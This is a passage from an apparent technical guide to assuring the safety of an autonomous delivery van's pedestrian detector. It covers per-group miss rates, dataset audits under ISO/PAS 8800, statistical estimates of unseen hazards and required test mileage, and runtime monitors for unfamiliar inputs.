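where p is a group's share of all pedestrians and m is its miss rate. If the vans start delivering near a retirement home where 2 percent of pedestrians use mobility scooters, the overall miss rate rises to 2 percent. This is 20 times the test figure, although the detector has not changed.

Reporting the miss rate for each group would expose this failure, but only if the groups are large enough. Suppose the test set contains just three scooter users and the detector finds all of them. If its true miss rate for such users is m, it had a probability of (1 − m)³ of doing so. Setting this to 0.05 gives

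m = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

The perfect score therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only miss rates above 63 percent. To lower that bound to 1 percent, the company would need to show that the system detects 299 scooter users without a miss. They should be different people in different places, because 299 video frames of one person mostly repeat the same test.

Researchers have found large gaps of this kind in real detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that their miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports higher miss rates for people seen from the side and for people standing with their legs together, as many do when waiting at a crossing.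 The van's detector may do better than these research models, but the company can check only if the test images are labelled by age and pose.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting the risk for one group to, say, 5/4 of the risk for others. The company would also need an absolute limit, since a detector that misses a fifth of the people in every group would meet the relative one.

### Errors where examples are scarce

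Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, trained a classifier to tell from two distance readings whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. The training examples covered a small part of the possible readings. The classifier was almost 100 percent accurate on them but only 66 percent accurate on test examples, which the training set did not represent well. It remained highly confident even in regions where it had no examples, so engineers cannot find the gaps just by looking for low confidence. (This also complicates the design of run-time alarms for unfamiliar inputs.)

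Gu and Easwaran then developed a method that divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and scores each box by how densely the training examples fill it. They tested it on breast-cancer diagnosis, using 30 measurements per tissue sample, and looked at cases in which a neural network was at least 80 percent confident. The network was right 91.6 percent of the time in the better-covered boxes and 82.1 percent of the time in the sparsest ones. Its error rate was about twice as high in the sparsest boxes, although its average confidence was nearly the same, at 99.2 percent in the better-covered boxes and 98.1 percent in the sparsest.

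For a neural network using all 24 of the robot's sensors, dense and sparse boxes differed by about one percentage point or less. One likely reason is that these test samples were drawn at random from the same dataset as the training samples, so even the sparse boxes were not entirely new to the network.

Engineers can read the boundaries of the boxes to see where to collect more data. This is practical with a few dozen measurements, but an image has far too many pixel values. For the van, the engineers would have to apply the method to descriptions of each image, such as the light, the distance and the type of person.

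### Losses in medical imaging

Medical researchers can measure distribution shift fairly directly by testing a model on data from a scanner or hospital that contributed no training data. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) did this for software that estimates liver scarring from MRI, using 460 examinations from three scanners.

A common test, pooled cross-validation, splits all the examinations into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so every scanner appears in the training data each time. On one scanner, a model that used shape and texture measurements detected cirrhosis with an AUC of 0.726. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers trained the same model on only the other two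 scanners, its AUC fell to 0.171, far worse than guessing.

They traced the gap to a software error that had emptied the cut-out image of the liver in 115 examinations. The pooled score had hidden the error, probably because the model could learn the traces it left on each scanner. The fall to 0.171 is therefore better evidence that a test can miss a serious defect when its data resemble the training data too closely than it is of how a new scanner affects a sound model.

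*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the chest X-ray model that performed best within one public dataset had a sensitivity of 0.001 on another, so it detected only about one in a thousand of the findings it should have. Most models had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. Their ability to rank images suffered less than the scores that depend on a cut-off between "positive" and "negative", so part of the problem was that the cut-off did not suit the new hospital. Engineers may be able to correct the cut-off with some labelled local images, without retraining the whole model.

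A fall in the score alone does not show its cause. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the source of the dataset Pritha and colleagues used, tested generalisation on 70 held-out patients from a separate scanner. Liu, Shi and colleagues point out that these patients differed from the rest in hospital, scanner, field strength, imaging protocol and mix of disease stages all at once.

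The labels can differ too. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) examines models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans from four centres and labels from seven annotators. When the annotator changed, labelling differences accounted for an average loss of 7.4 points in the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's. When the centre changed, imaging differences accounted for an average loss of 6.5 points. Both varied widely, with standard deviations of about 9 points. If the van company expands to a second city and hires a new labelling firm, part of any drop in the detector's score could come from differences in labelling.

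### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards, so the van's hazard list has to come from the methods described earlier.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's requirements for data. The manufacturer must define a life cycle for its datasets, from collection through verification to maintenance. It must analyse the datasets for shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement, find the root causes and specify countermeasures. Every dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement. If the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, the engineers must report this to the people developing the wider system.

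The manufacturer must also identify the properties that make a dataset safe to use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine from the specification, including accuracy, completeness, independence and representativeness. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night. Training and test sets are not independent if neighbouring frames from the same video are split between them.

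ISO explains that AI applications vary too much for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers therefore have to choose and justify their own numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement of at least 10,000 fully annotated images. This is easy to check, but 10,000 pictures of one sunny street would meet it. A requirement for 300 different mobility-scooter users in the test set, 100 of them shown at night, would be more useful to the van company.

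### Comparing the hazard list with the data

An audit should start from the hazard list, because counting what the dataset contains cannot uncover a category that nobody thought to label. For each hazard, engineers look for examples in both the training and the test data.

In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) used an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain and how they relate, to look for gaps in a set of emergency-vehicle images. Their ontology had six kinds of vehicle, drawn largely from online knowledge bases, and a separate list of image conditions such as blur and fog. They labelled every image with the entries that applied to it and ran a query to count the examples of each entry.

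They then trained three detectors on about 500 images each. The detector whose training data included tow trucks identified 15 of 16 in a special test, while the one trained without them identified none. In fog, the detector trained with foggy images was right in 10 of 15 cases, and the one trained without them was right in 6.

The tow-truck result was almost certain in advance, since a detector is very unlikely to predict a label missing from its training data. The fog result could be chance with so few images, and the full training set had only 20 foggy ones. The detector trained without fog had the highest overall precision of the three, 0.74 compared with 0.41 for the detector trained on the full data. Its recall was lower, but a team choosing by precision would have picked the dataset with a known gap.

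The experiment shows that counting can find an entry on the list that is missing from the training data. It does not test whether the list is complete.

### Counting cases and combinations

The count should be of different people and occasions, not images. It should also cover combinations of conditions, which quickly become scarce. If the van's test set has 100 scooter users, with 10% seen at night and 5% of those in heavy rain, the expected number seen at night in heavy rain is 0.5.

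Hawkins's worked example, a traffic-sign detector, has the same problem. One requirement is for samples of "each viable combination" of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations may not be viable, but most of the rest would have one image at best. Hawkins's check of the data lists the levels of rain, fog and glare separately, so it cannot show whether the dataset contains the combinations.

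A more realistic target is to cover every pair of values. The ten five-value attributes described earlier have millions of combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values, and one image covers 45 of them. Covering pairs misses failures that need three conditions together, such as a dark coat on a wet road at night. The engineers can use the hazard list to choose which triples to add.

Merging categories can hide a shortage of examples. In Hawkins's example, signs warning of particular animals were too rare, so the engineers combined them into one class. This is reasonable if the vehicle should respond to them all the same way, but the detector could still miss most of the signs for one animal while scoring well on the class as a whole.

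### Checking labels and collection conditions

The engineers should next check a sample of the labels by hand, especially for rare groups. If the labellers left scooter users unlabelled, the test cannot count the detector's failures to detect them. If the labellers marked some scooter users as pedestrians and others as vehicles, the detector has learned from contradictory examples.

Safety analysts also need to know where, when and with what equipment the company recorded the data. For example, ten thousand hours of driving recorded between April and September would contain no low winter sun. Hawkins's vehicle was meant for the UK, but the sign images were taken on German roads with a different camera from the vehicle's, so the engineers had to remove irrelevant signs and compare the two cameras.

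How engineers split the data into training and test sets also matters. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two public driving datasets used for mapping, in which the training and test sets often cover the same places. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers separated the two sets geographically. The van company should keep some whole districts out of the training data, much as Pritha and colleagues kept out all the data from one scanner.

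### Collecting, synthesising or excluding

Once the audit has found a gap, the company can collect real examples, make synthetic ones, or keep the van out of the condition.

Real examples are the strongest evidence because they contain details that nobody specified, but they are slow to collect. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a mobility scooter, the vans will pass about 300,000 pedestrians before they have recorded 300 such users. Using a purpose-built dataset is faster. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) offers 2,000 images of groups that most training data under-represent, including people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Only 196 of these are test images, divided among all the groups.

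Synthetic examples are cheap to produce, come with exact labels, and can show rare combinations of conditions or dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. In Hawkins's example, the data included too few images with heavy rain, so the engineers added rain and glare with generative AI and fog with simple mathematical models, then checked random samples of the AI-generated images. But synthetic images vary only in ways that their makers or the generator provide, and a detector may learn to recognise artificial rain without performing better in real rain.

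The evidence on training with synthetic image variations is mixed. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) used an audit of tissue-slide models to choose artificial variations for retraining, and the retrained model did better on real slides from a hospital not in its training data. Pritha and colleagues trained a model with artificial variations in brightness, blur and noise, but it did no better than the original on scanners not in the training data. The company should therefore use synthetic images mainly for training and judge the result on real ones.

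Exclusion is the quickest remedy and needs no new data, but the company has to be able to enforce it. The company can keep the vans off a street when the sun is low ahead of them, because the sun's position is predictable, but it cannot plan around mobility scooters in this way.

Part of the van's audit might look like this:

| Circumstance | People in training data | People in test data | Missed in test | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Remedy |
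|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user, daylight | 240 | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | Collect more during test drives |
| Mobility-scooter user | 12 | 3 | 0 | 63% | Recruit scooter users for staged crossings |
| Person with umbrella and pram, heavy rain, dusk | 0 | 0 | Not tested | None | Synthesise for training, stage for testing |
| Anyone in front of low winter sun | 0 | 0 | Not tested | None | Exclude those streets and hours until winter recordings exist |

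After adding examples, the engineers should retrain the detector and repeat the tests for every group, since an improvement for scooter users could come with more misses in other groups. The new test cases must stay out of the training data. Otherwise, tests on the 300 scooter users will show only how well the detector recognizes examples it was trained on.

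## Estimating how much remains unseen

An audit of the training data starts from the hazard list, so it cannot reveal circumstances nobody has listed. The company can still estimate how often its vans will meet such circumstances. It needs to know how many kinds of unusual event appeared only once in the test log, and how long the vans drove without hurting anyone.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

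For the van, the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts scenarios might contain these examples, numbered as Madala and Do show them:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a mobility-scooter user, whom the detector may miss | Area 1: a pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight |
| Unknown | Area 3: a person in a striped coat | Area 4: a person in a penguin costume, whom the detector would find |

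Engineers can stage the scenarios in area 2 and estimate the risk from each one, but they cannot do this for area 3, whose scenarios nobody has thought of. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) therefore covers the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios separately, in clause 11. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that manufacturers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly but must use statistics-based testing to prove that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. This testing has to sample ordinary driving, because tests drawn from the hazard list would contain only known scenarios.

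The standard sets no numerical limit on the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes its wording, that this likelihood should be "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, but manufacturers have to choose and defend their own limit.

The company should measure area 3 by how often its vans will encounter a scenario in it, not by how many scenarios it contains. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century are less dangerous than one that occurs every week. A diagram of the four areas can obscure this by suggesting that the number of scenarios in each area is what matters.

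### Counting the types seen once

Suppose the van's test drivers noted 400 unusual encounters in their 10,000 hours, and the analysts sorted these into 160 types, such as "person carrying a large mirror" and "dog pulling a skateboarder". The drivers saw 100 of these types only once and the other 60 more than once.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use such counts in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If the order of the encounters is random, any of the 400 was equally likely to come last. The last one would have been new to the analysts only if its type appeared nowhere among the other 399, which is true of the 100 encounters whose types were seen only once. The last encounter therefore had a 100/400, or 25 percent, chance of being new, and the next has about the same chance.

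The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next unusual encounter is of type i. The probability that type i has not appeared in n encounters is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected probability that the next encounter is of a new type, called the missing mass, is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the expression for the missing mass, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n. With hundreds of encounters the difference is small, so

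missing mass ≈ (types seen once) / (all encounters).

The analysts can make this estimate without knowing how many unseen types exist or how rare they are. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of an estimate from n encounters is at worst about 0.62/n. For 400 encounters, the typical error is no more than four percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 17 and 33 percent.

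A van has an unusual encounter about every 25 hours. If a quarter of these encounters are of a new type, a van meets a new type about every 100 hours, and the full fleet meets about 20 new types a day.

This rate falls as the list grows. The Good–Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes alongside the Good–Turing one, forecasts how many new types will appear in further driving. If the further driving is t times as long as the log, the forecast is

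tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …,

where Φ₁ is the number of types seen once, Φ₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The fleet's first day is a fifth as long as the log. If 25 types appeared twice and 12 three times, the forecast for that day is 20 − 1 + 0.1, or about 19 new types. Once t exceeds 1, which happens after five days of fleet driving, the later terms can grow quickly and the forecast becomes unreliable. The company should then recalculate it from the longer log.

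Most new types will be harmless, but the company can apply the same method to the dangerous ones. If the test drivers had to brake in five of the 100 one-off encounters, the probability that the next unusual encounter is both new and hazardous is about 5/400. That is one new hazardous type every 2,000 hours, or one a day for the fleet. Five is a small count, so the true rate could easily be one every three days or two a day. Even so, this estimate is much better evidence about area 3 than the absence of injuries, because the test drivers prevented some injuries.

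If the engineers correct the van's response to all five, the estimate stays the same, because it concerns types that have not appeared yet. It falls only if a correction also helps with unfamiliar cases.

### Finer categories, more surprises

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the analysts sort the encounters. The same 400 could produce any of these results:

| Sorting | Types | Seen once | Next encounters that will be new | New types for the fleet |
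|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "object in the road" | 20 | 4 | 1% | 0.8 a day |
| As in the log | 160 | 100 | 25% | 20 a day |
| Fine, with light and weather added | 280 | 220 | 55% | 44 a day |

The streets are the same in all three rows. A manager who wanted a better figure could merge categories to get one, so the team should settle the categories before anyone counts. As with hazard descriptions, each category should be as broad as a single test or safety measure can cover.

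*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates the effect using data from wearable motion sensors. It estimates the share of future use that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78. The thinly covered share rose as the number of states grew. With an even finer division, about 95 percent of use fell in states with fewer than five examples.

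Pal and colleagues found about the same 95 percent when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and they take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. It probably is, but the matching figures are weak evidence for that, since a finer or coarser set of states would have changed either one. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero, so their figures leave out the states that are missing altogether.

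Their formula for overall accuracy is more useful to the van company. If B is the share of encounters in thinly covered types, then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on covered types + B × accuracy on the rest.

Suppose the van responds correctly to 99.9 percent of familiar unusual encounters and 90 percent of new ones. With B at 25 percent, it responds correctly to 97.4 percent overall. Even if it handled every familiar type perfectly, this would rise only to 97.5 percent. Nearly all the errors come from new types, so the company most needs to know the van's success rate on those. It can estimate that rate from how the van behaved the first time it met each type.

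### What a clean record proves

The company's 10,000 hours without an injury are evidence about every scenario on the streets, whether or not anybody listed it. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

After 10,000 test hours without an injury, the upper bound on the van's injury rate is 3 per 10,000 hours. A van with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing those hours without injuring anyone. At the bound, the full fleet would injure somebody on more than half of its working days on average, if no two injuries fell on the same day, and the test log is not enough to rule this out.

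To support a target of one injury in ten million hours, the company would need 30 million hours without an injury, which would take the fleet about 41 years. A single injury during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 65 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that "95 percent confidence" has two meanings. In the calculation above, it means that a system with an injury rate above the bound would probably have failed the test, not that the rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also state how likely each rate seemed before the test.

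### The mileage problem, 2016 and 2026

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. As Zhao and colleagues recount, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a rate 20 percent lower would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for some deaths.

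Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to the news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). Waymo has therefore covered RAND's smaller distance, but it drove most of those miles carrying passengers after release, so it did not have this total when it had to decide whether to release the cars.

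Waymo's total mileage does not answer RAND's question. The 275 million miles must be driven without a death by a system that stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software and added cities. Its published comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries.

The evidence is much stronger for more frequent harms. Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is below about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The comparison has some gaps. For example, Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report before publication, but a few such cases would not eliminate a difference this large.

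The van company cannot use this record because its vehicle and detector are different. The record is also too short for the company's target of 30 million hours. At an average of 15 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 18 million hours to drive.

### Adding prior belief cautiously

A van that has passed rigorous checks before it reaches the road should need less test driving than one nobody knows anything about. Bayesian inference can take those checks into account. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible injury rate. This set of probabilities is called the prior, and the assessor updates it with the test results. If no injuries occur during the test, however, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and assessors who choose a prior for mathematical convenience may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

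Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to self-driving cars, requires the assessor to state only a probability θ that the rate already meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the rate that no vehicle could beat. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the rate is below p, where p is higher than ε. If the test contains no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. To reach confidence c, the system then needs a failure-free run of

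T = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question, setting a goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. One who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

For the van, let p be one injury in ten million hours and ε one in a billion. The requirements for 95 percent confidence are:

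| Prior confidence that the van meets the goal | Injury-free hours needed | Years of fleet driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 71 |
| 50% | 30 million | 41 |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 10 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The danger is clear in the last row, where an assessor who is already 95 percent sure that the van is 100 times better than it needs to be does not have to drive it at all. The method prevents hidden optimism in the shape of the prior, but it provides no check on θ itself.

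Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. A separate emergency brake that engineers can analyse completely might justify some confidence. A θ of 90 percent for the van's detector is hard to justify, since few comparable systems have been in use long enough to show how often such confidence is right.

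The method also becomes much stricter after a failure. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. This is because the good version of the car in the worst-case prior would kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, so one death nearly rules that version out. It takes a very large number of miles without another death to make it plausible again.

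### Koopman's argument about many rare types

Risk may not shrink steadily during testing, even though engineers correct the problems they find. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, uses two imaginary cars to show why. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and drives a billion miles in testing.

The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles it meets each type about ten times, so the engineers can find and correct nearly everything. The second car faces 100,000 types, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Over the same distance it also meets about 1,000 surprises, but almost all are of different types. After the engineers have corrected them, 99 percent of the types remain, and the average distance between surprises has grown from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

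Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail, meaning that very rare types together make up a large share of the total. Both cars have the same test mileage and number of surprises, but their Good–Turing estimates differ. For the first car, hardly any type appears just once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is 99 percent. A company can check its own log to see which case it resembles. The van's analysts, who have five one-off hazardous encounters, should compare that number with all the hazardous encounters in the log. If the total is six, most of the danger comes from types they will probably never see twice.

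Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine into a rare situation. A car should stop and then go if a person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but it should wait if a road worker is holding a similar sign on a loose pole. Every training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough of these combinations. Koopman also doubts that new training examples always correct a problem, and points to press reports that Waymo's cars kept mishandling school buses after a school district tried to help train the cars.

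Koopman concludes that companies will probably not solve the heavy-tail problem by training in the foreseeable future. This is plausible if solving it means finding every type of surprise, though Koopman himself says that was never the safety question. The example of the imaginary cars assumes a rate of one surprise per million miles, so it does not show that the total risk is high. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries suggests that the total can be small even though its cars keep meeting new situations. The argument shows that a company with a heavy tail cannot reduce the total much by correcting one type at a time. It needs measures that work for many types at once, such as driving slowly near anything upright at the kerb.

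### When the estimates fail

All these calculations assume that future driving resembles past driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) and other work by Koopman describe several ways in which it does not.

Streets change over time, so a test log contains no data on a new kind of scooter that arrives next spring. A log from one season may also contain no Halloween and no first day of school, both on Koopman's list of local oddities. Moving to another city changes more. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for the claim described above. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles there. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required.

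Zhao and colleagues give the same figures for a new version of the software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, counts every update, which may come weekly, as a potential threat to the value of earlier experience. If the van company replaces its software every two weeks, each version drives 28,000 hours. Unless evidence carries over from earlier versions, an injury-free record for one version supports only the claim that the rate is below about one injury in 9,000 hours. Koopman and Wagner consider repeating the full road programme before each update unaffordable.

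Dependent events can also distort the count of new types. Suppose 40 of the 400 encounters were with the same broken traffic light, which the vans passed repeatedly in one week. These are one event, and counting them once leaves 361 encounters and 101 one-offs, which raises the estimated share of new types from 25 to 28 percent. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup illustrate the opposite danger, that one unusual situation can cause several collisions before anyone responds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to results that depend on each other, but the assessor still has to judge how strong the dependence might be.

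Finally, the log may not contain every harm. A cyclist who swerves around a braking van and falls behind it may not appear in the van's data. Waymo cites an official American estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. If the van company missed the same share, its clean record would support a bound of 4.4 injuries per 10,000 hours instead of 3. The Good–Turing count has a similar weakness, because it includes only encounters that a test driver or the software recognised as unusual. If the software classified a man in a striped coat as a barrier, it would not flag him as new.

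Vague records can mislead a safety assessor even when they are complete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a dangerous plan. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous plan through. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor might try to be careful by making pessimistic assumptions about the missing details. Salako and Muhammad prove that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of failure takes work because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

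### Combining judgement, experiments and simulation

Proving safety through road mileage would have taken decades, which was longer than BMW could wait. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for building the whole car first and then trying to prove its safety only by driving it. They also criticize ISO 21448 for suggesting that a risk target for the whole vehicle be broken down into targets for its components without clearly explaining how.

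In their framework, experts first identify the scenarios in which the car could behave dangerously and the factors that might matter in each, such as rain or another vehicle's speed. Designed experiments, which vary several factors in a planned way, help show which factors affect the sensors. The engineers then use field data to estimate how often each condition occurs and how often each sensor fails in it. A computer simulation draws conditions and sensor failures at random from these estimates, runs the driving system through the scenario many times, and counts the collisions and likely injuries. Finally, the engineers vary the uncertain inputs to see which affect the result most, and so where more data would help.

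This can save a lot of test driving, as in the three-sensor example, but the result can be wrong if the analysis omits a condition. If low sun blinds the camera and the lidar together in one in 10,000 encounters, the car fails to brake about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. The framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance for this reason, though analysts still have to think of a shared cause or find it in the data.

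BMW's system also had an easier task than the van. It drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, where experts can list a larger share of what may happen. On city streets, the simulated risk would cover only the listed scenarios, so the company would have to add an allowance for the unlisted ones.

The company can roughly estimate that allowance from the one-off encounters. If a van encounters a new type of hazard every 2,000 hours, the company can meet its target of one injury in ten million hours only if at most one in 5,000 of these encounters ends in an injury. Even at that rate, the target would allow no injuries from the hazards already on the list.

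## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

The fleet could encounter a new type of hazard about once a day, and the company cannot test its vans on hazards nobody has thought of. A van may still be able to detect unfamiliar conditions in time to slow down or stop. For this it needs a runtime monitor, software that checks the detector while the van is driving and raises an alarm when the detector's output may be wrong.

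*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check for. A domain monitor checks for conditions outside the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike those the training data represent. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong about the current input, whether or not that input is unusual. The last two can give different results, because a pedestrian detector may find a person in a penguin costume and miss an ordinary pedestrian at noon.

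### Checking the domain directly

A domain monitor compares sensor readings with written limits, such as the van's limits on rain and light, and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them. Engineers can verify and certify these rules much like other conventional software.

The rules cover only conditions that somebody has written down and a sensor can measure. A person in a striped coat on a dry afternoon, for example, breaks none of the van's limits. Dario and colleagues studied a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The system's operating domain required clear daylight and good weather, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude.

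The same rules are also useful before release for checking the training data. Dario and colleagues applied their rules to a public set of 12,212 training images and found that only about 64 percent were inside the domain.

### Measuring distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution monitor can be very simple. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in every training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if any of these four values is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

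More elaborate methods use the detector's own features, the numbers in one of its last layers. A common one works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features of each.
2. For each class, such as "pedestrian", calculate the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features z, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), to each class and keep the smallest.
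4. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, which the engineers might choose so that 99 percent of familiar images pass.

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. Gu and Easwaran use their boxes for the same purpose, with control passing to a backup when an input falls in a box with too few training examples.

A monitor can also compare batches of images with the training data. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes one for traffic signs. The engineers blurred and fogged some test images, measured how far each batch of 50 differed from the training data, and fitted a curve that converts this distance into an expected error rate. Batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and batches of house numbers between 0.88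 and 1.

That is a clear separation, but house numbers are an easy test. When the engineers compared everyday photographs with German street scenes for person detection, the unfamiliar batches scored only about 0.45. A batch method suits gradual changes, such as a dirty lens or a new city, but one striped coat among 50 images would barely change the score.

### Comparing several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. The models should agree on inputs for which the training data determine the answer. On other inputs, their outputs depend on inductive bias and chance and may differ, so the monitor treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

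The usual measure uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even chance between two answers. If a model gives probability p to "pedestrian", its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability. Subtracting the average of their individual entropies leaves the part that comes from disagreement:

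disagreement = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ).

Researchers usually read the average entropy as aleatory uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. With four models, three cases are instructive:

| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | Total (bits) | Average within models (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
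| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When every model gives a 0.5 probability that a pedestrian is present, perhaps because the image shows a distant blur, the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous image and the models do not disagree. When two models give probabilities near 1 and two give probabilities near 0, almost all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

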